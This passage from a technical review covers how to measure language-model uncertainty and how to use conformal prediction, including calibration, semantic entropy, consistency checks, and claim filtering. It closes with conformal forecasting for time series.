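where n_g is the number of answers in group g, N is the total, and the other two terms are the group's average confidence and its share of right answers.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a confidence score ranks answers. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect confidence score has an AUROC of 1, and one that is no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5.

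Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right. If it reports 60% confidence for every answer, its calibration error is 0, but its AUROC is only 0.5 because every pair of answers ties. If it reports 99% for each right answer and 95% for each wrong one, its AUROC is 1, but its calibration error is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 95 = 38.6 percentage points. The second score is easier to repair, because anyone with enough labelled examples could see that answers with 95% confidence are always wrong and lower their confidence to 0%. Adjusting the first score in this way could not separate right answers from wrong ones, because they all have the same confidence.

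A well-calibrated model can still get most questions wrong. Kalai and colleagues give an example of the opposite case, in which a model answers every question correctly but reports 0% confidence, so its calibration error is 100%.

### Token probabilities

The simplest score is the probability the model gives its own answer, which is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Pre-training tends to calibrate these probabilities, for a reason that Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the first version of their article, derive from the training objective. Training penalises the model by −log of the probability it gave each training text. Take the group T of all texts that the model gives more than some cut-off probability, multiply their probabilities by a factor s, and rescale so that all probabilities still add up to 1. At s = 1, the slope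 of the average penalty has the size

δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|,

where p̂(T) is the probability that the model gives the group and p(T) is the group's true share of the text. If δ is not 0, a slightly different s would lower the penalty, so training tends to close the gap. This is a weak form of calibration, since it concerns a single cut-off, and even a model that gives every text the same probability would satisfy it.

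Later training can make a pre-trained model less well calibrated. In OpenAI's 2023 measurements on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pre-training and less so after reinforcement learning.

Free text is also hard to score because the model divides probability between different wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". Longer answers get lower probabilities because they have more tokens, so many researchers average the log-probability per token. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes this correction as having some practical success but little theoretical justification.

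Xu (2025), in *TECP*, uses the model's hesitation at each token instead:

U = −Σ_t Σ_v p_t(v) · log p_t(v),

where p_t(v) is the probability of token v at position t. The inner sum is the entropy at that position, which is 0 when only one token is possible and grows as more tokens become plausible. But the total still grows with length, and a model may hesitate between two synonyms when only one fact is plausible.

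### Confidence in words

Asking a model how confident it is requires no access to its probabilities, but the number it gives is generated text and may not match how often the model is right. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions from dozens of fields, includes a measure of this mismatch, called calibration error. According to Kalai and colleagues, every reported accuracy was below 30% in mid-2025, and most models had calibration errors above 70%. A model that got 20% of the questions right while claiming 90% confidence each time would have an error of 70 points. Newer models have since replaced those, and the error may be much smaller on everyday questions because the exam's questions were chosen to be hard.

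P(True), a method from Kadavath and colleagues (2022), combines the first two sources. The model produces several answers, then is shown them along with its preferred answer and judges whether that answer is true or false. The score is the probability it gives to "true". *The System Hallucination Scale*, a 2026 paper on measuring how reliable people find language models, cites the same work as evidence that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false items.

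### Agreement between repeated answers

If a model has no information about a fact, its answer may change from one run to the next. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for one researcher's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Farquhar and colleagues call such wrong and arbitrary answers "confabulations".

Counting different wordings would overstate the uncertainty, so Farquhar and colleagues count different meanings. Their method, semantic entropy, has three steps:

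1. Ask the model the same question several times, usually ten, with the normal amount of randomness.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. A second language model judges this.
3. Compute the entropy over the groups, SE = −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each group.

If the token probabilities are available, p is the total probability of the answers in a group, rescaled so that p sums to 1 across the groups. Otherwise, p is the group's share of the answers, which worked about as well in the experiments.

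Suppose ten answers fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1. With natural logarithms, the entropy is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80 nats,

a nat being the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give 2.30 nats. Ten answers with one meaning give 0, however differently they are worded and even if all of them are wrong. A model that learned a common misconception from its training text can therefore repeat it with a semantic entropy of 0.

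The method can also group answers incorrectly. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when a television company launched its digital service, some answers gave only the year and others gave the exact date. The method put these compatible answers in separate groups and therefore reported uncertainty.

A long text contains many claims, and two versions may differ because they mention different facts. In a test on biographies written by GPT-4, a model split each text into claims and wrote questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the method computed the entropy over these answers and the original claim. On 150 claims about 21 people, the entropy predicted errors better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true. P(True) did slightly better only when the system discarded at least the most doubtful 20% of claims.

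### Probes and a comparison from 2024

Developers can also train a probe, like the one in Anthropic's latest jailbreak detector, to predict from a model's activations whether its answer will be right. This requires questions with known answers and access to the model's internals.

Farquhar and colleagues compared a simple probe with three other scores on six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. They used 400 test questions from each of five datasets, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and school mathematics. The table gives the average AUROC over the 30 combinations of model and dataset.

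| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Entropy over wordings | 0.691 |
| Probe on activations | 0.687 |

An AUROC of 0.79 means that, given one right and one wrong answer, the score rates the right one as more uncertain about one time in five. If the scores of right and wrong answers each followed a bell curve of the same width, a threshold that caught 80% of the errors would also flag about 38% of the right answers. Such a score is good enough to decide which answers to check first, but a system that refused every flagged question would lose many right answers.

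The probe did worse when its training and test questions came from different collections, whereas semantic entropy needs no training. But the comparison is not strong evidence against probes in general, because this one was a basic classifier that read only the model's final internal state. The models date from 2023, and P(True) improved with model size, so it may have caught up since. The researchers also removed the passages that came with some questions, because the models made too few mistakes when given them. The results are now mainly useful as evidence that grouping answers by meaning predicts errors better than counting each wording separately.

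### Two answers from newer models

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested a cruder form of agreement on four reasoning models released in 2025. Each model answered the 4,326 short factual questions of the SimpleQA test twice, then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the system gave the first answer; otherwise it abstained.

The table shows, as percentages, each system's accuracy and a score equal to the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. Subtracting this score from the accuracy gives the share of wrong answers. The last two columns count only the questions that each system answered.

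| Model | Right, no check | Wrong, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check | Error rate, no check | Error rate, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 | 28 | 13 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 | 47 | 25 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 | 49 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 | 45 | 37 |

The check removed more wrong answers than right ones from every model, so disagreement between runs is still a useful warning sign with reasoning models. It helped Claude Opus 4.5 least, which already declined about a third of the questions without the check, so perhaps fewer of its remaining errors were arbitrary. With all four models, many wrong answers survived because the model gave the same wrong answer twice or misjudged the comparison. Ten answers might catch more of them, but the model would have to reason through the question again for each one.

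The same experiment tested whether the models could act on their own uncertainty. The researchers told them how much credit they would get for abstaining. If an abstention earns 75% of the credit for a right answer, for example, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 75%. The models abstained more as this threshold rose, but not enough. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, each model would have scored higher by abstaining on every question, so fewer than 75% and 90% of the answers it gave, respectively, were right.

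Kalai and colleagues caution that their comparison of models was not controlled, because they used default settings and did not equalise cost. The questions in SimpleQA also cover isolated facts, so the error rates do not carry over to other kinds of work.

### Repeated runs of an agent

Agreement between repeated runs is harder to use as an uncertainty score for agents. Two runs can fix the same fault in a program with different code, which makes them harder to compare than two answers to a factual question. Repeated runs may also repeat real actions, such as sending e-mails, unless the developer can run the agent in a copy of the real system.

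The consistency score of Rabanser and colleagues, (2p − 1)², depends only on p, the fraction of runs that succeed, so it doesn't require comparing answers. However, it needs enough runs. An agent that succeeds half the time should score 0, but five runs can't split evenly, and the agent's score over five runs averages 0.2.

Confidence in each step can also be a poor guide to success on the whole task. If an agent has a 95% chance of getting each of 20 steps right, independently, its chance of getting all of them right is 0.95^20, or about 36%. A score based only on the final message would miss a mistake in the third step. The same applies to models that reason before answering. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) notes that their uncertainty can come from the reasoning as well as from the final output. The tests by Farquhar and by Kalai and their colleagues did not include agents, so they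 are weak evidence of how well any of these scores would predict an agent's failures.

### Whether grading teaches overconfidence

Kalai and colleagues blame part of the overconfidence on tests that give no credit for "I don't know". They begin with pre-training, which they argue makes some errors unavoidable for a calibrated model. Any language model can serve as a judge of whether a statement is valid, by accepting statements to which it gives a high enough probability. In a test where half the statements are valid and half are random errors, Kalai and colleagues prove that

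generation error ≥ 2 · (judging error) − |V| / |E| − δ,

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements and δ is the calibration gap from pre-training. For birthdays, |V| / |E| is small because each person has 364 wrong dates. If nothing in the training text separates the right date from the others, the judging error is large, and a calibrated model must then generate many wrong dates.

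In a simplified setting where facts follow no pattern, a model's error rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training text, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The idea comes from Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen once in a sample to estimate how much remained unseen.

Fine-tuning could then teach the model to abstain, but tests that reward guessing work against this. A penalty for mistakes would change the incentive. Let p be the chance that an answer is right. If a wrong answer costs L points and abstaining earns 0, guessing earns p − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive only when

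p > L / (1 + L).

If a test gives one point for a correct answer and zero for abstaining, a 3-point penalty for wrong answers makes answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence, and a 9-point penalty only above 90%. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but under its grading instructions "I don't know" could still score lower than an answer with factual errors.

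On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% of the questions right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and abstained on the rest. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made almost four times as many mistakes. When the researchers told both models that mistakes carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini guessed more and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini.

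Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question, so that a model can guess in an exam and abstain when mistakes are harmful. Under this scoring, the agreement check improved the scores of all four larger models at every penalty they tried, although it had lowered their ordinary accuracy. (With no penalty, the check chose the better of two answers instead of abstaining.) A developer judged by these scores would have a reason to adopt the check.

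These results show that common tests reward guessing, but not how much of the models' overconfidence comes from that reward. The experiments changed the instructions and scoring for models that had already been trained. To measure the effect on training, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models under different grading rules and compare them.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the argument about grading but adds two other plausible causes: training on human preferences, which can reward confident answers whether or not they are right, and fine-tuning that concentrates probability on fewer answers. GPT-4's loss of calibration after reinforcement learning fits any of these explanations. If people prefer confident answers, changing the tests would remove only part of the reward for confidence.

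Others argue that no change in grading could eliminate hallucinations. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, do sums with a calculator, and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would never state a falsehood but would be much less useful than a chatbot. The two claims are compatible because the proof counts any answer other than the true one as a hallucination, which would include "I don't know".

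Better search and reasoning would mean models have to guess less often, but *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the paper, argues that accuracy will never reach 100% because the answers to some questions can't be found. Kalai and colleagues also concede that their proposal has practical limits, since users rarely state a confidence threshold, and marking answers only as right, wrong or abstained leaves no room for a hedged guess. A model could therefore learn to abstain when it should on tests that state the penalty for wrong answers, yet still present guesses as fact in ordinary conversation.

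### From a score to an error rate

A user who needs at most 5% of answers to be wrong can't choose a threshold from any of these scores alone, because neither a semantic entropy of 0.80 nats nor a given level of agreement corresponds to a fixed chance of error. In the SimpleQA test, answers that passed the same consistency check were wrong 13% of the time with Gemini 3 Pro and 37% of the time with Claude Opus 4.5. The rate would also change with different questions, since a model may repeat the same mistakes in medicine but give varied ones in sport.

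According to Xu, scores of this kind can separate right answers from wrong ones but do not provably limit the risk of error. To get such a limit, a user has to choose the threshold by a rule that is mathematically proved to guarantee it, such as the rule used in split conformal prediction.

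## Conformal prediction tested on language models

Split conformal prediction can turn any of these scores into a threshold with a guarantee, but someone must first choose what to guarantee. In *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, Ashby, Nguyen and Luo review 106 papers that apply conformal methods to language models, the earliest from 2023. Some of these methods output a set of multiple-choice options that should include the right one. Others aim to include at least one acceptable answer among several drafts, to produce an answer with no false claims, or to limit wrong answers when the model may decline to answer.

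### Sets of multiple-choice options

A multiple-choice question lists every possible answer, so standard conformal prediction needs no changes. Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested it on LLaMA-13B, a small open-weight model, in *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*. They used 16 subjects from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions with four options each. The nonconformity score was 1 minus the model's probability for an option, averaged over ten versions of the prompt. For each subject, they randomly split the questions evenly between calibration and testing, and repeated this 100 times.

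Average coverage met the 90% target in all 16 subjects. The sets were larger in subjects where the model was less accurate, such as formal logic and college chemistry, and smaller in easier ones such as marketing. Within a subject, the model's top answer was right more often when the set was small. In most subjects, even sets with a single option contained the right answer close to 90% of the time, although the theorem guarantees coverage only on average over sets of all sizes. Taking the most probable option for every question gave much lower coverage.

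Averaging over 100 splits hides the variation between them. The smallest subjects had about 50 calibration questions, so their coverage has a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. Someone who calibrates only once could easily get 86% or 94%. Kumar and colleagues set a separate threshold for each subject. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) used one threshold for 16 MMLU subjects with Llama 2 7B. Overall coverage was on target, but it was too high in professional medicine and too low in clinical knowledge. The second experiment is closer to how a chatbot is used when it takes questions on any subject.

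Many commercial models don't reveal token probabilities, but a user can ask the same question many times and count the answers. *Survey of Conformal Predictions for LLMs*, a blog review, describes a 2024 method by Su and colleagues that draws about 30 answers and combines their frequencies with measures of how much they vary and how similar they are in meaning. *Conformal P-Value in Multiple-Choice Question Answering Tasks with Provable Risk Control* (Ye, 2025) also uses frequencies, and reports that error rates on MMLU and MMLU-Pro matched the chosen levels. Ye also found that the sets shrank as the permitted error rate rose. This would happen with any score, because permitting more errors can only remove options from the sets, so it doesn't support Ye's inference that set size measures uncertainty.

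Methods without token probabilities did better on average than methods with them, producing smaller sets and coverage closer to the target, especially on open-ended tasks. Ashby and colleagues had expected the opposite, since these methods have less information. The smaller sets are a real advantage, but the difference in coverage is harder to interpret because the theorem guarantees coverage with any score. The difference may come from small calibration sets, tied scores or tests that break the theorem's assumptions.

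### Drawing answers until one should be right

Nobody can list every possible free-text answer, so Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, build the set by sampling:

1. Draw a new answer from the model.
2. Discard it if its estimated quality is too low or it is too similar to an answer already in the set. Otherwise, add it.
3. Stop if the estimated confidence that the set contains an acceptable answer is high enough, or if the sampling budget has run out. Otherwise, draw again.

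This procedure has three thresholds, for quality, similarity and confidence, so the usual ranking argument does not apply. Quach and colleagues instead use Learn Then Test, which treats a combination of thresholds as failing too often unless the calibration data make that implausible.

Suppose the permitted failure rate ε is 20%, and one combination fails on 10 of 100 calibration prompts. If its true failure rate were above 20%, the chance of seeing 10 or fewer failures would be below 0.6%. If the user tests ten combinations and accepts a total risk δ of 10% that any bad one passes, each test can have a 1% risk, so this combination passes. One with 11 failures would not, because the chance would be about 1.3%. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration data, the set is guaranteed to contain an acceptable answer at least 1 − ε of the time. Unlike marginal coverage, this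 guarantee limits the risk that an unlucky calibration set leads to a failure rate above ε.

Quach and colleagues applied the method to question answering, summarisation and radiology reports, where they compared each draft's findings with a radiologist's. They report reaching many of their coverage targets within a limited number of drafts.

Other coverage targets are impossible to meet. If a model never produces a right answer to 15% of questions, even the loosest thresholds leave the set without one 15% of the time, so the method can't reach 90% coverage. Coverage is also limited when the model rarely produces a right answer. If each draft has a 2% chance of being right, 20 independent drafts include a right one only about 33% of the time. With a four-option multiple-choice question, the method can always return every option, but free text has no such fallback. When no combination of thresholds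 passes, Quach and colleagues have the user reject the task or accept a trivial solution. Both leave the user without a useful guarantee but avoid giving a false one.

A developer can check whether a coverage target is feasible by drawing the full budget of answers for every calibration prompt. The share of prompts with at least one acceptable answer estimates the highest coverage any thresholds could achieve with that budget.

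For a single prompt, it also helps to estimate the missing mass, which is the total probability of answers that have not yet appeared. Turing's idea about things seen once applies here too. If six of 20 drafts give answers that appear only once, the next draft has roughly a 30% chance of giving a new answer, so more sampling may help. But a low estimate does not mean that the set contains a correct answer, because a model that gives the same wrong answer 20 times has an estimated missing mass of zero.

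### Thresholds that depend on the question

A single threshold can also give hard questions too little coverage and easy ones too much. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) lets the threshold vary with features of the prompt, such as how badly a second model rates the drafts on average. The paper's theorem guarantees coverage weighted by the features the user chooses, with the same kind of condition on a function h as described earlier.

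The test used answers from Llama 3 8B to TriviaQA (general-knowledge questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). The table gives the percentage coverage overall and in the worst-covered group of questions, and the average number of drafts in each prediction set. Target coverage was 80% for TriviaQA and 95% for GSM8K.

| Method | TriviaQA: overall | Worst group | Drafts | GSM8K: overall | Worst group | Drafts |
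|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of drafts for every question | 81.6 | 69.7 | 1.75 | 96.4 | 86.5 | 1.00 |
| One threshold (split conformal) | 80.0 | 65.1 | 1.43 | 95.1 | 79.9 | 4.73 |
| Learned threshold, no conformal correction | 79.6 | 76.3 | 1.69 | 94.9 | 88.5 | 4.01 |
| Conformal threshold by prompt, shortened sets | 76.2 | 65.4 | 1.21 | 94.8 | 88.5 | 2.35 |
| Conformal threshold by prompt, with safety margin | 80.1 | 76.3 | 1.72 | 95.2 | 88.8 | 4.59 |

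Varying the threshold raised coverage in the worst group by 11 points on TriviaQA and 9 on GSM8K, compared with split conformal prediction. The learned threshold did almost as well without a conformal correction, so most of this improvement came from learning which questions are hard. The correction is still useful because it provides a coverage guarantee.

The theorem covers only the full set. The version with shortened sets missed the TriviaQA target by almost 4 points, although it looks efficient. It drops accepted drafts that come after the best-rated one, and some of those are right.

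On GSM8K, the simplest method, using a single draft per problem, produced the most useful output. It gave 96.4% coverage, above the target, while split conformal prediction kept nearly all five available drafts. The single draft's coverage in the worst group was only about 2 points lower than that of the best conformal method. Researchers should therefore compare conformal sets with a short, fixed-length list.

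### Removing doubtful claims

A long answer often mixes true and false statements, so a set of complete answers may not contain one that is entirely right. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced a method that filters a single answer instead. A program splits the answer into claims that can be checked separately. For example, Rubashevskii and colleagues split a sentence about Paris into one claim that it is the capital of France and another about when it was founded. The method gives each claim a confidence score and deletes the claims that score at or below a threshold.

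To set the threshold, the developer needs calibration answers whose claims someone has marked as true or false. Each answer's score is the highest confidence given to any of its false claims, or 0 if it has none. Suppose nine calibration answers have these scores:

0, 0, 0.15, 0.30, 0.35, 0.42, 0.50, 0.61, 0.90.

With α = 0.2, the rule gives k = ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, so the threshold is the eighth smallest score, 0.61. If a new answer has four claims with confidences of 0.95, 0.80, 0.58 and 0.40, the method keeps the first two.

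By the same ranking argument as before, there is at least an 80% chance that the new answer's score is no higher than the threshold. In that case, the method deletes all the false claims in the answer. With α = 0.05, k would be 10, which is more than the number of calibration answers, so the method would have to delete every claim.

### Answers with little left in them

An empty answer contains no false claims, so a method can satisfy the guarantee by deleting everything, and in practice it may come close to doing so. Rubashevskii and colleagues generated 300 texts on each of eight topics, including biographies, cities and films. With an 80% target, Mohri and Hashimoto's method removed 82% of the correct claims from Mistral 7B's texts and 81% from Gemma 3 12B's. An average of 3.7 claims per text remained for Mistral and 4.6 for Gemma.

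The guarantee is hard to meet because a single false claim makes the whole text count as a failure. The reported figures imply that Mistral's texts had more than 20 claims each, about four of them false. The filter had to remove every false claim from 80% of such texts, using scores that separated false claims from true ones poorly. On a measure of how well a score finds false claims, where 1 is perfect, the best-performing score reached 0.36 for Mistral, compared with 0.19 for random guessing.

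A better confidence score would let the filter keep more true claims. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) trained the score to keep as many as possible under the guarantee. In reasoning, claims also depend on one another. If a proof says that p² is even because p² = 2q², the conclusion has no support once the filter deletes the equation. Rubin-Toles and colleagues (2025) therefore kept a step only if the filter also kept every step it relies on. With their hand-made confidence scores, the filter removed up to 60% of true claims at strict targets. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng, 2026) extended Cherian and colleagues' training approach to reasoning.

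Hittesdorf and colleagues trained a simple model to combine up to 30 features of each step, such as its position in the argument and how often it recurs when the language model solves the problem again. They tested it on GPT-5-mini's solutions to 202 competition problems from MATH. With a 97% target, the filter kept an average of 1.76 claims per solution, compared with 0.73 for the hand-made score, and coverage came within half a percentage point of the target. But the average solution had 7.3 claims, so the filter still deleted about three quarters of them, and at targets of 98% and above it deleted them all.

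A true claim can get a low score, because agreement between runs is evidence of truth only when the model tends to reach the truth by the same method. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-5-mini solved a problem with Vieta's formulas, a valid technique that it rarely used when asked again. All 12 claims were correct, but the filter deleted every one when it used the hand-made score, which depends on how often a step recurs, and kept nine when it used the trained score.

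Filtering a finished solution also wastes the work done after a mistake. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models*, instead stop the reasoning when its uncertainty score passes a calibrated threshold. The proof requires that this score never fall as the reasoning gets longer, so they add a penalty for every step. They can't compute how large the penalty must be for every possible input, so they estimate it from calibration data.

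With a 90% target, 91% of outputs on MATH contained no false step, and the method kept 35% of the steps. On GSM8K, 92% of outputs contained no false step and the method kept 27% of the steps; on general-knowledge questions, the figures were 90% and 25%. The earlier method of filtering finished answers had kept 17% of the steps on average on the general-knowledge questions and often returned nothing. Wang and colleagues also tried the opposite guarantee, that the output contains every true step. This guarantee avoids cutting an argument short, but the method removed only 4% to 10% of the steps at the same target.

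Wang and colleagues also let the model rethink risky steps. On GSM8K with Llama 3.1 8B, stopping early corrected 43% of wrong final answers and spoiled 16% of right ones, while filtering afterwards corrected 12% and spoiled 70%. Stopping early is clearly better, but subtracting 16 from 43, as they do, does not give the change in accuracy, because one is a percentage of wrong answers and the other of right answers. At those rates, a model that starts with more than about 73% of its answers right would get worse, because it would spoil more answers than it corrected.

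### Uneven coverage across topics

Claim filtering has the same weakness as other methods that guarantee only average coverage. The table shows the percentage of filtered texts from Gemma 3 12B that contained no false claims when Rubashevskii and colleagues calibrated on all eight topics together. The target was 80%. "One threshold" is the method of Mohri and Hashimoto, "by prompt" adjusts the threshold to each prompt, and "by topic" sets a separate threshold for each topic.

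| Topic | One threshold | By prompt | By topic | Cherian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artworks | 65.1 | 81.2 | 80.0 | 81.8 |
| Events | 74.0 | 77.7 | 79.4 | 82.8 |
| Biographies | 75.4 | 79.8 | 79.7 | 82.5 |
| Landmarks | 79.8 | 79.3 | 80.5 | 82.2 |
| Books | 86.1 | 81.0 | 80.8 | 82.1 |
| Inventions | 86.1 | 80.1 | 79.3 | 82.2 |
| Cities | 86.1 | 81.4 | 81.0 | 82.2 |
| Films | 87.7 | 80.0 | 80.2 | 81.2 |

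With one threshold, more than a third of the texts about artworks contained a false claim, although the average was on target. A separate threshold for each topic solves this if the developer knows the topic of every prompt. Cherian and colleagues' method, which also used topic labels in this test, kept the share of texts without a false claim above 80% in every topic. However, it removed more claims than the single threshold did in all eight topics.

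Rubashevskii and colleagues' own method needs no labels. It converts the prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, from which a small neural network predicts how high the threshold should be. The method divides the confidence scores by that prediction and calibrates a single threshold for the rescaled scores. The developer trains the network on separate data, so the rescaled scores are still exchangeable and the proof of average coverage still holds. There is no such proof for coverage on each topic, which depends on how well the network predicts.

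Adjusting the threshold did not make the filter delete more claims overall. The filter deleted more claims about artworks (89% instead of 81%) and fewer about inventions (83% instead of 88%). But coverage within a topic varied more between random splits of the data, so a developer who calibrates once could still get an uneven result. This method and the one by Cherian and colleagues largely correct the differences between topics, but the filtered texts remain short.

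### Who decides what is true

All these guarantees depend on the calibration labels. A multiple-choice exam has an answer key, but for free text a person or another model has to decide what is true. Hittesdorf and colleagues had two annotators with a strong background in mathematics label the MATH solutions. Rubashevskii and colleagues used GPT-4o to label the claims in thousands of texts.

A judge that is too strict marks true claims as false, which raises the threshold and makes the filter delete more than it needs to. A judge that is too lenient does more damage because it can make the filter keep false claims. In the example with nine answers, suppose the judge wrongly accepts the false claim with a confidence of 0.61, and the next most confident false claim in that answer has a confidence of 0.20. The eighth smallest score is then 0.50, so the filter keeps the new answer's claim with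 a confidence of 0.58, which it should have deleted.

Testing with the same judge can't reveal this error. If GPT-4o labels both the calibration texts and the test texts, measured coverage is how often GPT-4o finds no false claims. That rate may match the target even when GPT-4o regularly misses a certain kind of mistake. Automated judges of jailbreaks have the same problem when a defence uses them as a filter.

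Rubashevskii and colleagues compared GPT-4o's judgements of 40 claims with human judgements. GPT-4o's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.898 out of 1. Most of the disagreements were correct claims that GPT-4o had marked as false, the safer kind of error. But with the usual share of errors, 40 claims would include only about six to eight false ones, too few to measure how often GPT-4o misses a falsehood.

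A developer can make the labels more reliable by having experts label a smaller calibration set, but coverage then varies more, and strict targets may leave nothing in the answer. Better labels also don't establish what is true when experts disagree or a claim is vague. In those cases, the guarantee is about agreement with a chosen judge.

### Declining to answer

The guarantees differ in how they treat an empty output. An empty set of options or drafts counts as a miss, while an answer with every claim deleted counts as a success. In 2024, Yadkori and colleagues proposed guarantees that count only wrong answers as failures, so the model can decline to answer without penalty.

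Conformal risk control, which limits an average loss, can limit how often a language model answers wrongly. Let the loss be 1 if the model answers wrongly and 0 if it answers correctly or declines. Raising the confidence threshold makes the model decline more often, which never increases this loss. With 199 calibration questions and a limit of 5%, the chosen threshold is the lowest one at which the model answers at most nine of them wrongly, because (9 + 1)/200 = 5%.

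The limit on wrong answers applies to all questions, including those the model declines. If the model answers only 40% of them, wrong answers could make up 12.5% of the answers a user sees. A direct limit on that share requires the harder guarantee that Angelopoulos studied.

A calibrated threshold also avoids relying on the model to decide when to abstain. According to the *Survey of Conformal Predictions for LLMs*, a 2026 study by Machcha and colleagues found that even highly accurate models often failed to abstain from answering medical questions when they were uncertain. Giving them an explicit option to abstain helped far more than removing information from the questions, while larger models and more elaborate prompts helped little. These findings describe the models' behaviour and provide no guarantee on their error rates.

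### Using a set to make a decision

A prediction set may help a model answer a question. *Prune 'n Predict* (Vishwakarma and colleagues, 2025) asks a model a multiple-choice question again, listing only the options in its conformal set. If the set contains C and D, the model chooses between those two. The survey reports that this consistently improved accuracy over asking the original question once.

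The second attempt can succeed only if the set contains the right answer, so 95% coverage limits average accuracy to 95%. A higher coverage target raises this limit but leaves more wrong options in the question. Vishwakarma and colleagues therefore also train the score to produce smaller sets with the same coverage.

None of the experiments described here tested whether people make better decisions with prediction sets. A doctor who sees three possible diagnoses may remember one she had overlooked, or may give too much weight to a wrong one. A controlled trial should compare conformal sets with both a single answer and a fixed-length list that has the same coverage. Without the fixed-length list, researchers could not tell whether an improvement came from seeing several answers or from the number of answers varying with the model's uncertainty.

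## Conformal prediction in time-series forecasting

Many of the experiments on language models split their questions at random between calibration and testing, which makes the two groups exchangeable. In forecasting, the calibration errors come from the past and the value to predict comes later, so a random split is impossible. Conformal prediction for a time series, such as daily temperature or monthly sales, therefore needs either a weaker assumption than exchangeability or a weaker guarantee.

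### Three ways that order matters

Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues (2025), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting*, give an example of each of the main problems.

Dependence between observations is the least severe way a time series can violate exchangeability. For example, hot days tend to follow hot days. If the calibration errors come from a long mild spell, they will be small and the prediction intervals will be narrow. If a heatwave follows, the model will probably make large errors on consecutive days. Shuffling the days would break up the heatwave, so the possible orders are not equally likely.

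A sudden break in the data is worse. Suppose a website has about 1,000 visitors a day from January to November, and the interval extends 100 visitors either side of the forecast. On 1 December, traffic permanently triples after a viral video features the site. If the model still predicts 1,000 visitors, the interval will miss the actual number every day from then on.

When volatility clusters, the size of the forecast errors changes while their average stays at zero. On the stock market, for example, turbulent days tend to follow turbulent days, and calm days tend to follow calm ones. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1% in calm periods and 3% in turbulent ones. A 90% interval calibrated on calm days extends 1.645% either side of the forecast and contains the outcome on only 42% of turbulent days.

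### When the ordinary method is good enough

Split conformal prediction still works approximately if the series is stationary, meaning that its distribution does not change over time, and forgets its past quickly. For such a series, Stocker and colleagues prove that

coverage ≥ 1 − α − (ε_cal + δ_cal + ε_train).

The first two terms allow for an unrepresentative calibration set. With probability at least 1 − δ_cal, the share of calibration errors below any given threshold is within ε_cal of the true share. The last term allows for dependence between the training data and the new case.

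All three terms are small when the calibration set is long and the series' dependence on its past fades quickly. The proof measures this dependence by how far the values a or more steps ahead are from being independent of the past. In one of the article's simulated series, each value is 0.8 times the previous one plus random noise. The correlation between values a steps apart is then 0.8^a, which is 11% after 10 steps and 1% after 20.

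This result takes care of the temperature example if the calibration period is long enough to include some heatwaves. A series with clustered volatility can also be stationary, in which case coverage over many years will be about right. The misses will still bunch together in turbulent months, when an investor most needs the interval. The result offers little protection against a break like the website's. (Stocker and colleagues call split conformal prediction "transductive", but that is the usual name for full conformal prediction. The usual name for the split version is "inductive".)

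### Giving recent errors more weight

If the series changes over time, recent errors are a better guide than old ones. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, build this into the threshold:

1. Choose a number ρ slightly below 1. Give the latest calibration error a weight of ρ, the one before it ρ², and so on.
2. Treat the unknown error of the new case as infinite and give it a weight of 1. Divide every weight by the total.
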